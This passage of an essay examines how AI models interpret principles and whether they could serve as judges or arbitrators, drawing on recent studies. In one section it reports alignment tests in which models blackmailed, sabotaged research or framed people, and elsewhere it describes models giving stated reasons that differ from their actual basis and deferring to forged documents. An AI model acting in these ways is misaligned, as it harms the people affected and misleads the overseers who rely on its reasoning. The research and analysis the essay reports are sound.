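In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have answers too obvious to show a model what to do in a difficult case. One-sided precedents have the same limitation, because an example in which all five values support the same response does not show which should prevail when they conflict.

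### Training on cases or on reasons

Anthropic has compared ways of teaching a model its principles. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, started from tests in which a model working on its own in a fictional company could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime to achieve its goal. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 per cent of these tests on average. The researchers gave it different kinds of further training:

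| Further training | Amount of text, in tokens (word fragments) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with more explanation of the model's ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | close to zero |

The training cases in the second row are like precedents that record only who won, and those in the third are like precedents that include the judges' opinions. The model refused to do wrong in both sets of cases, so the reasons seem to account for much of the difference between the two rows.

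The result for advice is more surprising, because in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only helps them think it through. Training on this advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour, whereas training on cases like the test had not reduced misbehaviour in separate audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to match the relevant part of its constitution.

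In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

These results support OpenAI's view that models need to understand more than specific instructions. They come mainly from Anthropic's own tests on two of its smaller kinds of model. The researchers say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work, and the better responses may have differed from the others in ways besides giving reasons.

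The tests also had clear right answers. Any sensible reading of Claude's constitution forbids blackmail, so these were easy cases in Hart's sense, and the difficulty was getting the model to apply a clear principle in an unfamiliar setting. The study does not show whether learning the reasons helps when the principles themselves are unclear or conflict. Researchers could train several models on the reasons behind the principles that divided He and colleagues' panel, then check whether the models' verdicts move closer to what the drafters intended.

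## Which legal decisions should a machine make, and by which method?

An AI developer may choose how its models interpret the developer's own principles. A court or arbitrator that uses a machine makes a similar choice for other people, who are bound by the result. Those people have reason to care whether the machine applies the rule, follows the closest precedent or weighs interests, and whether it should decide their dispute at all.

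### A machine held to the rules

Suppose a benefits agency receives 100,000 appeals a year, and many arrive after the deadline. A program that applied the deadline as written would treat every claimant alike, and claimants could run it themselves before filing to see how it would rule. It would also make unpopular rulings that a judge might need courage to make. Each decision would cost very little, which matters to people who would otherwise wait months for a hearing or give up. If the deadline turned out to be too harsh, elected legislators could change it. Most of Scalia's reasons for rules therefore apply at least as well to machines as to judges.

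The first difficulty arises when a claimant files a day late because her lawyer was in hospital. The program rejects her appeal, while a judge might excuse the delay. Legislators could add an exception for illness, but they would then have to think of floods, postal strikes and everything else that makes people late.

A machine confined to existing rules would also stop the law from developing through cases. In the California surrogacy dispute, the child had legal parents only because an appeal court extended an existing rule to new facts. Legislators could have passed a new law, but the child needed legal parents sooner. Judges who hear routine cases also notice when an old rule has begun to work badly, and they would notice less often if machines decided all of those cases.

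In a hard case, a formalist machine needs a definition of "vehicle" or "state action", and whoever supplies the definition has largely decided the case. The ruling would then look like a deduction and hide the choice of definition, which is the fault Schauer found in *Lochner*. This objection is weak in easy cases, where people already agree on what the words cover.

### A machine that weighs policies

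A machine allowed to weigh consequences could excuse the claimant whose lawyer fell ill. It could read more evidence about a ruling's likely effects than any judge has time for, and apply the same weights in every case. If programmers set the weights as explicit numbers, as in Alexy's formula, critics could find the number they disputed, and correcting it would correct all later decisions.

The main objection is that nobody authorised a language model's priorities, which come from training by a private company. Voters elect legislators, and either voters or public officials choose judges, whose rulings higher courts can reverse. In the study of contract breach, Claude Opus 4.1 rarely recommended breaking a contract for profit and GPT-5 always did. If they ruled as they advised, a court that adopted either model would change its contract law without a vote.

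Legislators could try to set the weights themselves. Sentencing guidelines already do something somewhat similar, since they list which circumstances raise or lower a sentence and by how much. But legislators can weight only the interests they foresee. The town that banned vehicles from its park never compared quiet with children's pleasure in toy cars, so a machine that weighed one against the other would be making new policy.

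The objection is weaker in arbitration, where the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. Two companies arguing over an invoice can agree to be bound by a machine's weights, just as they could agree to toss a coin. They cannot agree on behalf of outsiders, and a defendant facing prison has made no such agreement.

### Would a perfect imitation count as law?

These arguments assume that a machine's ruling could be law if it were good enough. Avery (2026) questions that assumption in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, an essay in the *NYU Law Review Online*. Avery calls bias, inaccuracy and secrecy "easy" problems because people can describe what a solution would look like. The "hard" problem is whether a machine's output would have the authority of law even if it reproduced human legal reasoning perfectly. Few people care whether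 a correct answer in mathematics came from a human or a computer, but in law the source may matter.

One argument for a difference is that law depends on people deliberating together. Avery imagines a woman contesting a fine in a small-claims court. A program processes her statement, applies the rules correctly and rejects her case. But a hearing is also supposed to give her a person who listens, responds to her arguments and takes responsibility for the decision. A second argument, which Avery takes from the law professor Joshua Davis, is that moral judgment requires a first-person point of view. On this account, a judge must hold reasons as their own and be open to blame for them, which a system without consciousness cannot do. Avery acknowledges that AI systems might be conscious without our knowing it.

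Avery also ran an experiment about a ruling on the use of a public park. Participants read the same text but were given different accounts of how it was produced. The court was said to have worked alone, used AI for research, or merely approved an opinion that AI had researched and drafted. Participants thought the ruling had significantly less moral authority when AI had drafted it. AI research alone caused a smaller drop. Avery found the same pattern with legislation.

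The studies show that people respect a ruling less when AI writes it, but not that the ruling lacks authority. Avery compares law to an apple, and argues that something nobody ever saw as food would not really be an apple. But a person who refuses an apple after learning that it was grown in a laboratory has not shown that it isn't an apple. People's reactions to AI rulings may also fade as they get used to the technology, and Avery acknowledges that the studies are few and fairly small.

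Legal positivists, who hold that law depends on its source, reply more directly that if a valid statute gave AI rulings legal force, the rulings would be law. Avery answers that this would make them valid but not necessarily legitimate. That is a fair answer, but the hard problem then becomes whether people would have good reason to accept such rulings.

Other critics of AI judges start from a judge's tasks, which are to establish the facts, apply the law to them and justify the result. According to these critics, AI processes language without understanding it, so it cannot properly question a witness or interpret a nervous silence. They also think it cannot exercise discretion. When engineers explain an AI system's output, they reconstruct from outside how it arose, whereas a judge is supposed to give reasons as part of deciding. These critics think better models will not help, because AI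 differs from a human judge in kind, and that a country that wanted AI judges would first have to change its idea of what a judge is.

The law professor Eugene Volokh disagreed in 2019, arguing that people should assess an AI judge by its opinions and accept them if they persuade readers as well as human opinions do. Persuasiveness is a doubtful test, because a good advocate can persuade people of a wrong answer. A better reply to the critics is that many disputes involve no witnesses, so nobody has to interpret a silence. Their argument is therefore less convincing for disputes about documents than for trials with live testimony. Another reply is that language models can now produce arguments for either side of a hard case. If their lack of understanding never affected a decision, it would be hard to say what the losing party had been denied. The party might still want someone to answer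 for the decision, but a human who reviewed and signed it could do that.

### Stated reasons and actual reasons

A signature on a machine's decision is worth less if the signer does not know why the machine reached it. In his April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School, Eric Posner pointed out that AI systems produce plausible legal arguments that may not be the real basis for their decisions. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had models decide thousands of mock appeals and noticed that the winner a model named on its last line occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it.

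This matters least for formalism. If the premises are that no vehicle may enter the park and that a mobility scooter is a vehicle, the conclusion follows however it was produced, and a reader can check each step. In a language such as Catala, the steps the reader sees are the ones the computer carried out. But a reader still cannot tell why a language model used one definition of "vehicle" rather than another.

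When a model decides by analogy, a false reason can mislead later litigants. Suppose it admits a slow, quiet electric wheelchair because of the low speed, but its stated reason is the rider's difficulty in walking. Under Horty's reason model, the rider of a fast, quiet scooter who also has difficulty walking must now win. But the model that admitted the wheelchair might turn that rider away because the scooter is fast.

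The problem is worst for realism, because the weights given to competing values are the whole justification. Suppose a model's ruling comes with the explanation that protecting children outweighed free speech, but the ruling would have gone the other way if the arguments had been presented in a different order. On appeal, the losing side would then dispute a weight that had made no difference to the outcome.

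Human judges have this problem too, as the war-crimes experiment suggested. A model is easier to test in one respect, because researchers can change one fact and rerun the case hundreds of times. If a model's stated reason for admitting a scooter is that it was slow, they can double the scooter's speed and see whether the decision changes. But such tests detect only the influences that researchers think to vary.

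### How far better advocates sway AI judges

Suttle and Lillis varied the quality of the arguments. They took 15 appeals on which the human judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 arguments covering both sides of every case. Twenty judge set-ups, including some models at two levels of reasoning, then decided cases argued by two different advocates. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so a judge unaffected by the quality of advocacy would find for each advocate about half the time.

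The first two columns of results below are for advocates who had only the facts and the central legal question. The last column comes from a smaller test that reversed the order of the parties and their arguments.

| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins, average of all pairings | Stronger advocate's wins, most unequal pairing | Results that changed when the order was reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 73% | 18% |
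| Gemini 3 Pro, more reasoning | 61% | 67% | 11% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% |

GPT-5 nano seems the hardest to persuade, but mainly because it could not distinguish good arguments from bad ones. Reversing the order changed its results about as often as a coin toss would have. Given only an argument against its first answer, it switched in 82 per cent of trials, while Gemini 3.1 Pro with more reasoning switched in 7 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 11 per cent, but in 55 per cent when the prompt also included its earlier answer. Perhaps it treated the new argument as a correction from the user.

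A good judge should respond to good arguments, and these may explain some of the advocates' success. In eight contests between two copies of the same advocate model, only one copy had seen a summary of the arguments in the real case. That copy won more often in all eight, though usually by a small margin. But the AI judges rated GPT-4o poorly as an advocate, while two law graduates who compared the arguments did not. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are an uncertain standard.

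Arguments that relied mainly on the text of the law won more often than those that relied mainly on its purpose. This could mean AI judges lean towards formalism, but Suttle and Lillis warn that advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them. In that case, arguments from purpose would lose more often whatever the judge preferred.

Suttle (2026) points out in *Judge Dread?*, published in the Irish *Law Society Gazette*, that nobody knows whether human judges are easier or harder to sway than AI judges. Human courts already favour people who can afford good lawyers. An AI judge that was easier to persuade would increase this advantage, but a court could reduce it by having the same model write the best argument for each side.

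### False legal authority

A machine that applies rules also needs the right rules. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of European Union law affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered from memory, then with the real documents, and then with versions in which the researchers had changed details such as a date or an exception. The prompt allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading. The researchers also ran similar tests on medical questions.

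| Model | Law, from memory | Law, real documents | Law, altered documents | Medicine, altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 54.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 11.9% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25 per cent. Gemini scored lower than that when given altered documents. On more than half of the questions, it answered correctly from memory but incorrectly after reading the false text.

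Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models trust false authority too readily, especially in law. The contrast with medicine is weaker than they suggest, because five of the seven models also scored below 20 per cent on the altered medical texts. The test is also severe, since a skilful forgery of a regulation could fool a lawyer who had no other copy. But a lawyer could look the regulation up, and a court could require its software to take every law from the official database. Courts already have a related problem. Suttle mentions a database of 1,598 cases in which judges criticised AI-drafted submissions that cited nonexistent sources.

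Nearly all the models in the two studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. A court would still have to test the exact system it planned to use, including with weak advocates and false documents.

### Courts and arbitrators in 2026

Judges already use AI, though they remain responsible for the decisions. Avery describes how Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, asked ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise an area of law he already knew, and put the resulting paragraph in his judgment. German courts use systems that sort cases, extract facts and assemble draft judgments. Suttle cites research from Northwestern University suggesting that 60 per cent of US judges use AI tools in their work. That figure is weak evidence of how many let AI influence the result, because using AI to find precedents is very different from asking it who should win.

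In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, commented on a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in a Texas election case. The court was not sure whether that was the case before it. Borrowing a senator's words, it warned that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*. It added that the public must not think that judges outsource their judgment. Avery's experiment partly supports that worry, since even using AI for research lowered people's respect for a ruling. In the quoted passage, the court does not say which uses are acceptable.

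Private arbitration has gone further. The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced a tool for construction disputes between two parties who submit only documents. By late 2026 it also covered commercial disputes of this kind. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process:

1. Both parties agree to use the tool and submit their arguments and evidence.
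2. The AI summarises the submissions, and the parties check the summaries.
3. The AI analyses the main issues, and a human arbitrator gives feedback.
4. The AI drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues.

The American Arbitration Association reports that this is 20 to 25 per cent faster than its usual process and costs 35 to 45 per cent less. In October 2025 it published similar estimates from early testing. When asked then whether the tool suited complex or subjective cases, it answered "Not yet" (*Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*). The tool had not issued an award as of March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

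The association insists that a human always decides, but Suttle quotes its chief technology officer as saying the idea is "to let the AI lead", with a human to "review and validate" the output. The parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they cannot tell how much the arbitrator changed. The association could help by publishing how often arbitrators reverse the draft's result.

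Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitration award because of too much reliance on AI, and asks how anyone could detect such reliance if an award contained no glaring errors. Suttle mentions a Quebec case, apparently the same one, in which AI seemed to have drafted much of the award.

### Dividing the work by method

The association limits its tool by type of dispute. Another approach divides the work by method, so that machines apply clear rules and present competing analogies while people do the balancing. The two approaches would sort cases differently, because a construction dispute with no witnesses may depend on whether a delay was "reasonable", and a trial with ten witnesses may end over a missed deadline.

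Machines are well suited to applying clear rules, particularly when the parties can inspect the code. The parties still need a way to appeal to a human, because a program can repeat one legal error for hundreds of thousands of people, as Robodebt did. Machines could also help judges draw analogies. In *Denver Area*, a system could have compared the cable operator to both a publisher and a telephone company, and listed the rights that each comparison leaves out. A judge might then overlook any comparison the system didn't make. The order of the comparisons could also influence the judge, if people are as sensitive to order as some of the AI judges were.

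The stronger argument for having people do the balancing is that a public official has the authority to make the choice and can be held responsible for it. Posner said of close calls, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." It is harder to argue that people are better at balancing, because retired judges gave widely varying sentences for the same crime, and sympathy may sway judges without their admitting it. To be responsible for the choice, the official must do more than approve a draft. Avery cites research in which people deferred to AI on moral decisions and felt less responsible for them. A court could ask judges to record their own view before they see the machine's answer.

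The proposal also depends on recognising which kind of case each one is. A Catala program can report a conflict or a gap in the rules, and a solver can report that a conclusion does not follow. Neither detects doubt about the facts a user enters, such as whether a scooter is a "vehicle".

A court could also run a language model many times and treat a consistent answer as a sign of an easy case, but Suttle and Lillis's results count against this. Human appeal judges had disagreed about all 15 of their cases. Yet when the models were given no arguments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its most common answer up to 97 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.1 up to 93 per cent. A court that relied on consistency would have classed most of these hard cases as easy.

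Comparing different models, rewording the question and reversing the arguments should reveal more of the doubtful cases. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, and reversing the arguments changed fewer than one in five results for the leading models. None of these checks would flag the case of the claimant whose lawyer was in hospital, because the deadline is clear and only its fairness is in doubt.

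The parties are often best placed to notice such problems. A court could let either side ask for a human judge by pointing to a disputed definition, a competing precedent or an unjust result. But losing parties would have an incentive to object every time, and people without lawyers might not know what to object to. So the court could also have judges decide a random sample of the cases its system had classed as clear, without seeing the machine's answers, and investigate any differences.

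Some sorting mistakes are more serious than others. Sending an easy case to a judge wastes time and money, while treating a hard case as easy lets a programmer or an AI company make a choice that belongs to someone else. In a deportation or criminal case, any real doubt is a good reason to use a human judge. Two companies with a $900 invoice dispute may reasonably accept the risk.
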